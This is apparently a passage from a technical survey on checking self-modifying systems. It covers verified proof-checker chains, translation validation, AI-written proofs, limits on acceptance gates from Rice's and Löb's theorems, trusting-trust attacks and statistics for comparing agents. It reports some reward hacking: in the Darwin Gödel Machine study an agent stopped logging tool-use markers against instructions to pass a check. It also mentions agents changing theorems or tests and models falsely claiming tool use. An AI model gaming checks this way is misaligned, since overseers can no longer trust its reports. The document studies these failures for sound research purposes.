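A stronger checker could accept the swap as one step. But if any of its new rules were wrong, it might accept proofs of false statements, perhaps including a false proof that the next checker is safe. Before Milawa switches, the checker in use must therefore accept a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. In simplified form, it reads

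$$\forall x:\; New(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists p\,\big(First(p) \wedge concl(p) = concl(x)\big)$$

Whenever the new checker accepts some $x$ as a proof, a proof $p$ of the same conclusion must exist that the first checker would accept. The new checker can save so much work because nobody has to write $p$ out.

Davis went from the first checker to the full prover through eleven levels, because a direct proof in basic steps would have been too large. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, and the proof that it is safe involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. The proofs for all the levels together contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes. To compare the levels, Davis and Myreen also constructed one moderately difficult proof at each level and measured its size in conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

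| Level | What it adds | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Basic steps only | too large to construct | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling clauses | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Chains of equivalent terms | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core of splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
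| 7 | Full splitting into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Fast rewriting without conditions | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Fast rewriting with conditions | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

The last checker handled this proof about 190 times faster than the second, although the checkers at levels 5 and 10 were each slightly slower than the one before. The fidelity claims show only that each new checker accepts no statement that the first couldn't have proved. As Davis and Myreen note, a checker that rejected everything would satisfy them too. So Davis proved that each version was no less sound than the original, but the evidence that the later ones are more useful comes from measurement.

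Users find proofs through a deliberately unsafe interface that lets them skip proofs or add any axiom they like. This does no harm, because the kernel checks the finished proofs separately. On his site Kookamara, Davis explains that checker A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on, so anyone who trusts A can trust the rest.

Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to justify trust in A. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows that logic, and that Jitawa, the system they wrote to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly. Jitawa consists of about 8,200 machine instructions, plus a small unverified program that starts it. The final theorem is that Milawa, run on Jitawa with any input, either stops with an error message or prints only statements that are true in its logic.

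A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the theorem, so Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through all its levels on Jitawa, which took five days and produced no error. Their work also exposed two minor bugs in the kernel, although many careful people had already read its code. They could see no way to use either bug to prove a falsehood.

### Checking each change instead of the changer

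Milawa's proofs cover everything a new checker will ever do. Checking one result at a time can be much easier. It also suits a system that keeps changing how it modifies itself, since a proof about the old mechanism wouldn't apply to the new one.

In *translation validation*, a checker compares a program before and after a particular change. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman. *ForTress* (2026) reports that George Necula applied it to an optimizing compiler in 2000, and that production compilers now use it on a large scale.

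Suppose a compiler tries to replace $(x \times 2) \div 2$ with $x$ to save time. This is correct for ordinary numbers, but an 8-bit number goes back to 0 after 255. If $x$ is 200, doubling it gives 400 − 256 = 144, and half of that is 72. The validator finds this case and rejects the change, and the compiler can keep the original code. Even if the compiler keeps proposing the change, it does no harm, because the validator rejects it each time. If the compiler instead replaces $x \times 2$ with $x + x$, the validator can prove that the two agree for every $x$.

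*Proof-carrying code*, which Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, requires the supplier of a program to send a proof that the program obeys some rule, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The receiving computer works out from the program itself what must be proved, then checks the proof. If someone has altered the program so that it breaks the rule, the proof will fail the check. An acceptance gate can likewise treat a self-modified system as a supplier it doesn't need to trust.

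Both methods repeat the work for every change, and both reject a correct change if nobody can find the proof. They can guarantee that every accepted change has the property they check, but that property is usually equivalence or safety, so an accepted change may still be useless.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Language models have made proofs much easier to find, and a strict checker can reject the incorrect ones. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a language model writes proofs about changes made by the LLVM compiler tools. The small kernel of Lean, a proof system, then checks the proofs. Trivet validated changes that Alive2, the leading automatic validator, could not practically handle, but Trivet works only on code without loops or with some restricted kinds of loop.

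*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) goes further and lets AI agents write all the code and proofs, with no human review of either. The agents build checkers for solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the conditions can't, the solver can issue a certificate, a short argument that shows why. For the conditions "x or y", "not x" and "not y", the certificate could show that the first two imply y, which contradicts the third. The system accepts the solver's answer only if a verified checker approves the certificate. The agents also draft the specifications, but these are frozen after a review, so the agents that implement them cannot change them.

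That protection matters because an agent that can't prove a theorem might change the theorem, much as the sorting program changed its test. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), whose agents write proofs about the timing of computer tasks, guards against this with a script that compares each submitted file with the original and rejects it if anything outside the proof has changed, except for imports from trusted libraries.

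How much AI systems can prove varies widely with the task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on 4,006 programming problems in Lean. The best model, GPT-5, solved 38.0% of them, and 41.8% were solved by at least one model. Models did much better on DafnyBench, where they are given a program and have to add the missing hints that an automatic verifier needs to accept it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score there rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89%. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent called Aria proved every theorem it was given, including some from a collection in which earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight.

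These are shares of problems that people chose and stated formally, so they don't measure what share of its own edits a system could prove to be improvements. That share may well be lower, because many useful edits, such as a better instruction in a prompt, have no obvious corresponding theorem.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and way of working. A problem counts as solved only if a trusted copy of Lean accepts the agent's proof, so the agent cannot inflate its score by claiming false successes. But Lean only checks whether each proof is correct, so an evaluator still has to compare how many problems the old and new agents can solve to find out whether the new one is better.

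## What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can stop an agent from passing off an invalid proof as valid. But some improvements have no proof, a proof can establish the wrong claim, and Lean may itself have bugs.

### A candidate that runs the gate

Zhang and colleagues' undecidability result rules out an ideal gate, meaning one that is sound, complete and always reaches a verdict. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple score to show how any supposedly ideal gate fails. A program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

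Suppose someone has built the ideal gate, and the incumbent always prints 0, so its score is 0. Now consider a candidate with these instructions:

1. Run the gate on the incumbent and this candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, print 0.
3. If the gate rejects, print 1.

The gate always reaches a verdict, so it must fail in one of two ways. If it accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects the candidate, the candidate prints 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

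The candidate has to give the gate a copy of its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible, much as a program can print itself. The construction also works for any other score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. For example, a sorting program could run the gate on its own text, then drop repeated numbers if the gate accepts it and keep them if the gate rejects it.

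Moser and colleagues consider several ways around the result. One is to use a gate that relies on random coin flips and may be wrong up to a third of the time. But if such a gate always stops, another program can calculate the exact chance of acceptance by checking every sequence of flips, then accept when that chance is at least half. That program would be an ideal gate, which is impossible. Another is to hide the gate's code. This makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and a system that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

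Asking less of the gate doesn't help either. Suppose it only has to pick one improvement from any list that contains one. The first program on the list could print 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and the rest could be copies of the incumbent. The gate is then wrong whatever it does, because the first program is an improvement only if the gate doesn't pick it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of one Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For a fixed incumbent, "scores higher than the incumbent" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues add the explicit candidate, the version with a list, and an account of when the guarantees hold again.

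The theorem is about the worst case, in which a candidate runs the gate and adjusts its behaviour to the verdict. Most edits to a program don't run the gate, and an automatic gate can still work well on those. The theorem also doesn't cover gates that consult a person. But the worst case is less artificial than it looks, because an agent that has learned what an automated reviewer approves can also adjust its behaviour to the verdict it expects.

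### The improvements that have no proof

A gate that accepts a candidate only with a valid proof always reaches a verdict, because checking a proof takes a finite number of steps. The gate is also sound if its axioms and rules are sound, and in that case it cannot be complete.

Suppose the incumbent goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and prints 1 if it ever finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The candidate prints 1 immediately. The candidate is an improvement only if the incumbent never finds such a number, that is, only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is true. The gate couldn't accept the candidate until someone proved the conjecture.

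Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every change the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs in order of length. If the list included every improvement, the computer could also determine whether any given program prints 1. It would run the program while checking the list for the claim that a candidate that prints 1 improves on that program. Eventually, either the program would print 1 or the claim would appear. But no method can determine this for every program, so the list must be missing some improvements. If only finitely many were missing, someone could add them by hand to complete the list, which is impossible.

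Time limits restore both guarantees, but for a different score. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within $T$ steps. The gate can run both versions for $T$ steps and compare them, so it will always be right about this score. The troublesome candidate is no longer a problem, because it has to run the gate, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

The limit can differ between candidates, as long as the gate can calculate it in advance. But with a limit of 1,000 steps, the gate will reject a candidate that prints the right answer at step 1,001, even if the incumbent never prints it. Moser and colleagues also show that a series of accepted changes can raise the score measured with the limit while lowering the score measured without it.

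### Löb's theorem and the trustworthy successor

If the change under review is a new gate, the successor will check proofs and act on them. Ideally, the incumbent would first prove that the successor will accept only true statements, but it generally can't if both use the same logical system.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $S$ be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. One would hope that $S$ could prove, for any statement $A$,

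$$\text{if } A \text{ is provable in } S, \text{ then } A.$$

Löb showed that $S$ can prove this only for statements $A$ that it can already prove. If $A$ is the false statement 0 = 1, the line above amounts to the claim that $S$ is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The proof uses a sentence $C$ that means "if $C$ is provable in $S$, then $A$". Suppose $S$ can prove the line above for some $A$. Then the following reasoning can take place inside $S$:

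1. Suppose $C$ is provable. Then $S$ can also prove that $C$ is provable, since it can check the proof.
2. $C$ and the fact that $C$ is provable together imply $A$, so $A$ is provable.
3. By the line above, $A$ is true.
4. So if $C$ is provable, then $A$. But this is just what $C$ means, so $S$ has proved $C$.
5. $C$ is therefore provable, and $A$ follows.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out what this means for a machine that may act only on proved statements. Weaver (2013) gives a simple version in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine knows that the assistant never makes mistakes, but it can conclude only that $A$ is provable, not $A$ itself. It has to fetch the proof and check every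 line, even though it already knows that the proof is correct.

This is tedious but harmless when the proof is available and short enough to check. A gate that requires a new proof for every change, and checks each one with the same fixed checker, never has to rely on a successor's judgment. The problem arises when a system must approve a successor whose proofs nobody has written yet.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests others. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the default. Anyone who trusts the logic can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. But to justify installing a successor with the same design and an equally good default, the agent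 has to show that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. It can't show this with a standard set of axioms, so it rejects the successor even though the change is obviously safe.

Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes the system inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares also give an example, without formal logic, of how the same trust can lead to a bad decision. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It decides it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still be pressed later. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that can't trust its successor presses the button now, so the obstacle has one advantage.

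### What it costs to get round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to have each version approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be the usual axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ add the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$. But this allows only seven successors before the axioms are down to $T_0$, and each successor can prove less than the one before.

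Fallenstein and Soares prefer an endless sequence of systems in which each trusts the next, so the agent never runs out of systems to use. This works only for certain statements, such as "at every time, the system has not yet caused a disaster", that a finite computation could check for any particular time. That may be enough for many safety requirements. They also show how to compare total rewards using a statement of this form, if later rewards count for progressively less.

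Weaver suggests changing what the machine needs before it can act. If it may act on "$A$ is provable" as well as on $A$, the assistant's report is enough. But if it proves only "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable", it can't act, because it has proved neither statement on its own. Weaver therefore introduces *assertible* statements, those for which a perfect justification exists. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. But the system must do without the rule that a statement about assertibility is either true or false, and it can't generally infer $A$ from "$A$ is assertible".

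Stronger assumptions also help justify the step from "provable" to "true". Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, made this step available in HOL4, the theorem prover that Davis and Myreen used to verify Milawa. They defined a copy of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 and built a collection of sets in which the copy's statements have a meaning. Everything the copy proves is true in that collection, and further theorems link truth there to truth outside. To build the collection, they had to assume that an enormous infinite set exists, which the usual axioms of set theory can't prove. The inner copy can't use this assumption to trust a third copy, so repeating the step requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions.

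Other proposals replace certainty with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an approach by Paul Christiano in which a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The result shows that suitable probabilities should exist, but not how to compute them. According to Fallenstein and Soares, such a system still has almost the same procrastination paradox.

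Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use expected utility, since Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation at once, and assume that only outward behaviour affects utility. Any plan that includes self-modification then has the same utility as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent could work out all its decisions at once. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, they need a further assumption about how well its decisions fit together, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They present their results as sketches, and even a finished version would show only that an agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself,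 not that a proposed change is good.

The problem remains for systems with limited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the theorem by dropping one of the principles it depends on. Its agents know only true things, but they don't always know whether they know something.

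### Why Milawa is not a counterexample

Each of Milawa's proof checkers approves the next by proving the fidelity claim, that the first checker could have proved the same statements. This does not violate Löb's theorem, although it may seem to, because no checker proves that the next accepts only true statements. If the first checker could prove 0 = 1, a later one could prove it too, and the fidelity claim would still hold.

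Milawa's developers programmed its kernel to switch checkers once it has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim. The switch relies on the claim being true, but Milawa doesn't prove that accepting the proof justifies relying on it. The reason to believe that the first checker is sound comes from Davis and Myreen's work in HOL4, outside Milawa.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that can change even the rules of its own gate. The system is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level determines how the level below works. Any change needs a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that it preserves existing correct behaviour. For example, the gate lets the system define `(2 3 4)`, which was meaningless in the original language, as 2 × 3 × 4, because `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every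 numerical result. The system can change a gate's rules only by passing the gate at the level above, and Lean's kernel stays fixed.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

Even a perfect checker only establishes the theorem that someone wrote down. If the specification for a sorting program requires ascending order but doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Anyone who writes a specification should therefore try it on a few programs that ought to fail.

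Lu treats the link between acceptance and correctness as a separate assumption, which more careful checking can't justify. Suppose a checker makes random errors, accepting what it should at least two thirds of the time and what it shouldn't at most one third of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent runs is then wrong less than 0.4% of the time. But "should" here refers only to the checker's rules, so if they allow the empty list, the majority will accept it more reliably than a single run would.

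Compilers are a good test of how much this matters in practice. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if its compiled versions give different results, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

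The bugs that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert lay outside what its developers had proved. One involved an instruction that reserves memory on PowerPC processors. The instruction only has room for a number from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert used it with −44,432. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler was correct according to its specification. Luckily, the next program in the chain rejected the instruction. The proof had still clearly made the compiler better. CompCert had none of the errors that Yang and colleagues found in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, where most optimization takes place. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent testing it, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

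Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that groups of computers would stay consistent with one another. Through testing and reading the code, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---:|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
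| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Some of the bugs they found elsewhere were serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that carried out some requests twice could have passed verification. An evaluator with limited time should probably start with the places where proved code meets unproved code.

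Mathematicians have the same problem with formal statements. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, a formal version of a question by Paul Erdős. Aristotle found a proof and Lean accepted it, but the question has an easy form and a hard one, and Aristotle had proved the easy one. Early announcements presented the proof as the solution to a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years.

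The question is about sums of powers. Choose some whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1$$

For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can every sufficiently large number be written as a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power at most once? The answer depends on whether $d^0$, which is always 1, counts as a power. If it does, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, so every positive whole number can be written this way.

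The same argument works for any choice of numbers that satisfies the condition. Let $x$ be the next power on the list. For each chosen number $d$, the powers of $d$ already listed add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Adding these sums over all the chosen numbers gives at least $x-1$, which is enough for the argument.

In 1996 Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question, in which the 1s and any other small powers may be excluded and the chosen numbers must have no common factor. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts with 3, 4, 7 and 9, and its sums miss 5, 6 and 8, so the short argument fails. Erdős later stated the question without the condition about common factors. It is unclear whether he meant to allow the 1s, and checking a proof in Lean could not settle that.

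Such mismatches are common even in problems researchers use as tests. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal and ordinary-language versions of 488 competition-style problems and found that they differed for more than half.

A theorem can also be correct and mean what its author intended without showing an improvement. Lu gives an example from the experiment with programs that combine true-or-false inputs. With four inputs, the old system could combine the inputs within each pair using AND, OR or exclusive OR, but it always joined the two results with AND. It could never produce "the first two are true, or the last two are true". That program should return true when only the first two inputs are true. But all three operations return false for two false inputs, so the second pair gives false, and so does the final AND. A new system that may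 also change the final AND can produce this program.

The new system can therefore provably do something the old one never could. But it also has more programs to search through. With eight inputs, the number of functions it can produce rises from 81 to 2,187, and the better search procedure needs 10.42 calls to the checker on average instead of 5.56. With a tight enough limit on calls, the new system could solve fewer of the old tasks than the old one. Lu notes that a proof of wider ability doesn't establish that a better test score will carry over to actual use.

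### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is every part of a checking process that people rely on without checking. It usually includes the proof checker, the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, and the processor that runs it. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in verification tools, including one that could make a crash of the prover look like a successful proof.

Ken Thompson described a particularly awkward case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous one. Suppose the previous version's machine code contains a fault that makes the compiler mistranslate some other program and copy the fault into any new version of itself. The fault can then pass from one machine-code version to the next even when the source code is completely clean.

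Reading the source won't reveal such a fault, and a proof about the source won't rule it out. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help either, because the faulty version produces another faulty version. An evaluator might even be reassured to see the compiler reproduce itself exactly. Davis and Myreen's proof about Milawa is unusual because it extends to the machine code.

David Wheeler developed a practical test for such faults, which he explained in full in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Suppose compiler A may have the fault, and its machine code is supposed to be the result of compiling A's source with A itself. The evaluator also needs a second compiler, B:

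1. Compile A's source with B. The result, A1, should behave like A, but its machine code will probably look different because B translated it.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with the original machine code of A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, A and A1 are different translations of the same source, so they should produce identical output when given the same input. A2 should therefore match A exactly. If A has a hidden fault that B doesn't put into A1, A2 won't contain the fault and will differ from A.

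The test assumes that B translates A's source correctly and doesn't introduce the same hidden fault. B can have other bugs and be much slower than A. Matching faults would be difficult to plant in two compilers with separate histories, but if B descends from A, the comparison may be worth very little. Compilation must also be repeatable. If A writes the current time into its output, for instance, the files will differ even when nothing is wrong.

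Wheeler ran the test on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it detected a fault deliberately planted in a small Lisp compiler. A match shows only that A's machine code corresponds to its source. If the fault is in the source itself, B will translate it too and the files will still match, so someone also has to read the source.

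## Measuring performance on tasks

An evaluator measures how well a new version does its work by running the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and comparing their scores. A checked proof and a clean compiler don't show this. Nearly all claims that an AI agent has improved itself rest on task scores of this kind.

### Counting gains and losses

The tasks should resemble the work the system is meant for. For an agent that will fix bugs at one company, the evaluator could draw 200 past bugs at random from the company's records. Tasks that the incumbent has just failed make a poor sample. An incumbent with a 50% chance of solving each task will fail about 100 out of 200. If the evaluator keeps only those failed tasks, an identical copy will solve about 50 of them and appear much better than the incumbent.

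Both versions then attempt every task with the same tools, time limit and computing budget. Suppose the incumbent solves 100 of the 200 tasks and the candidate solves 110, a gain of 5 percentage points. Many different results could lie behind that figure, including these two:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both versions solve the task | 90 | 98 |
| Only the candidate solves it (gain) | 20 | 12 |
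| Only the incumbent solves it (loss) | 10 | 2 |
| Neither solves it | 80 | 88 |
| Headline gain | 5 points | 5 points |
| Two-sided sign test, $p$ | 0.10 | 0.013 |

Only the tasks on which the versions differ help to show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The *sign test* gives the probability that fair coins would split at least as unevenly as the tasks did. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses, where $g$ is the larger number, it is

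$$p = 2\sum_{k=g}^{g+l}\binom{g+l}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{g+l}$$

The 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. Thirty coins split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time, while 14 coins split 12 to 2 or more unevenly about 1.3% of the time. The evidence for an improvement is therefore much stronger in Case B, even though the headline gain is the same. With 60 gains and 50 losses, the headline gain would still be 5 points, but $p$ would be about 0.39.

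An evaluator who has only the totals must treat them as if they came from two unrelated sets of tasks, which gives a $p$ of about 0.32 in each of these cases. The counts also matter to users, since in Case A ten tasks that used to work now fail.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent solves 40 of the 200 tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the rest. Comparing it with an identical copy would show about 10 gains and 10 losses. Running each version five times on every task reduces this noise, and the evaluator can then count a task as a gain if the candidate solves it more often than the original does. But repeated runs don't replace more tasks. Ten tasks run 20 times each give 200 results but still cover only ten tasks, so the sign test should use a sample size of ten.

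The process that produced the candidate may also be random, so one good outcome could be luck. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies whose authors call their systems recursively self-improving. In 60% of them, the researchers tested the result on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. In only 22%, they repeated the whole process and tested the outcome of at least two runs. A language model did most of the classifying and made a fair number of mistakes. In a random sample that people also classified, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%.

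### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known test of this kind of self-modification comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that passes tasks to a language model and lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
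2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts more.
5. The archive keeps the new agent if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random, with weights that favour agents with high scores and few working children. For an agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ such children, the weight is

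$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that scores 50% and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that scores 20% and has none. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of producing successful descendants.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its edits pass tests that it hasn't seen. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. Scoring an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the system scored agents in stages, first on 10 tasks and then on 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted a further 140. This saves money but leads to some mistakes. An agent with a true success rate of 35% will pass the 40% mark about one time in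 six, and one with a true rate of 45% will miss it about a quarter of the time.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of 225. The original agent therefore solved 32 of the 225 tasks and the new one 69. Even in the worst case, where the new agent failed all 32 tasks the original had solved and solved 69 others, a sign test gives a $p$ of about 0.0003. If both agents scored the same on the 50 search tasks in the full evaluation as they had during the search, the new agent solved about 29% of the other 175 tasks and the original 14%. So the gain also appears on tasks that had almost no influence on the search.

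The changes were ordinary engineering. The original agent could only view or overwrite a whole file, while its descendants could view a few lines and replace specific text. They also tried again if their edit was empty or changed only test files, and some made several attempts and had a model choose the best. OpenHands, a human-designed agent using the same model, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The system had started from a deliberately simple agent and roughly caught up with human designers.

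### How much came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

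When the original agent made every modification, so that no agent could improve the one modifying it, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. Improvements to the modifying agent therefore account for at most 11 points on SWE-bench and at most 10 on Polyglot. The archive seems to have mattered more, since the score hardly changed without it.

The 10-point gap on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. If the full system's agent solved every task the control's agent did, plus five more, the sign test would give a $p$ of about 0.06. If the gap were the same but the control's agent had solved some tasks that the full system's agent didn't, $p$ would be higher. Repeated runs make the result more convincing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The paper gives no such figure for the controls, so it's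 hard to say how often a control would do as well by luck.

The comparison was also unequal in cost. All the runs had 80 rounds, but the full system's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run of either main control cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. Gains in the fixed-improver run did taper off early, which makes it less likely that another $12,000 would have closed the gap, but they didn't test this. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) makes a more even comparison between two self-improving coding systems. Both start from the same agent, and each gets 200 evaluations and 24 expansions, the steps that create new agents. Equal counts help, but one system's steps may still use more computing than the other's, so the evaluator should record the cost too.

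As Chen and colleagues explain, the fixed-improver control shows only whether it helps to let the improver change over a whole run. It doesn't show that a later improver is better than the original, because the two don't start from identical agents.

### Do the gains carry over?

An agent could raise its score by adapting to one model or one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the best agents out of the setting in which they had evolved:

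| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench, model replaced by o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, model replaced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, model replaced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, model replaced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

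The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, even though it was selected without using Polyglot. This is probably the paper's best evidence that some of the changes are useful for coding in general.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the results with other models that the improvements don't depend on a particular model. That is reasonable for SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the gains are about three tasks out of 225, which chance could easily produce. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the original agent's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification produced. Many of the Polyglot changes may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the other models didn't have.

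In a separate experiment, the system satisfied a check without solving the problem. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and the researchers ran the system to fix this. Their check relied on markers that the agent's software recorded whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications because it had stopped recording the markers, against instructions, which left the check with nothing to detect. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the check. A gate based only on the score would have chosen the wrong agent. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents gamed the check more often when the code wasn't hidden.

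### When the benchmark is faulty

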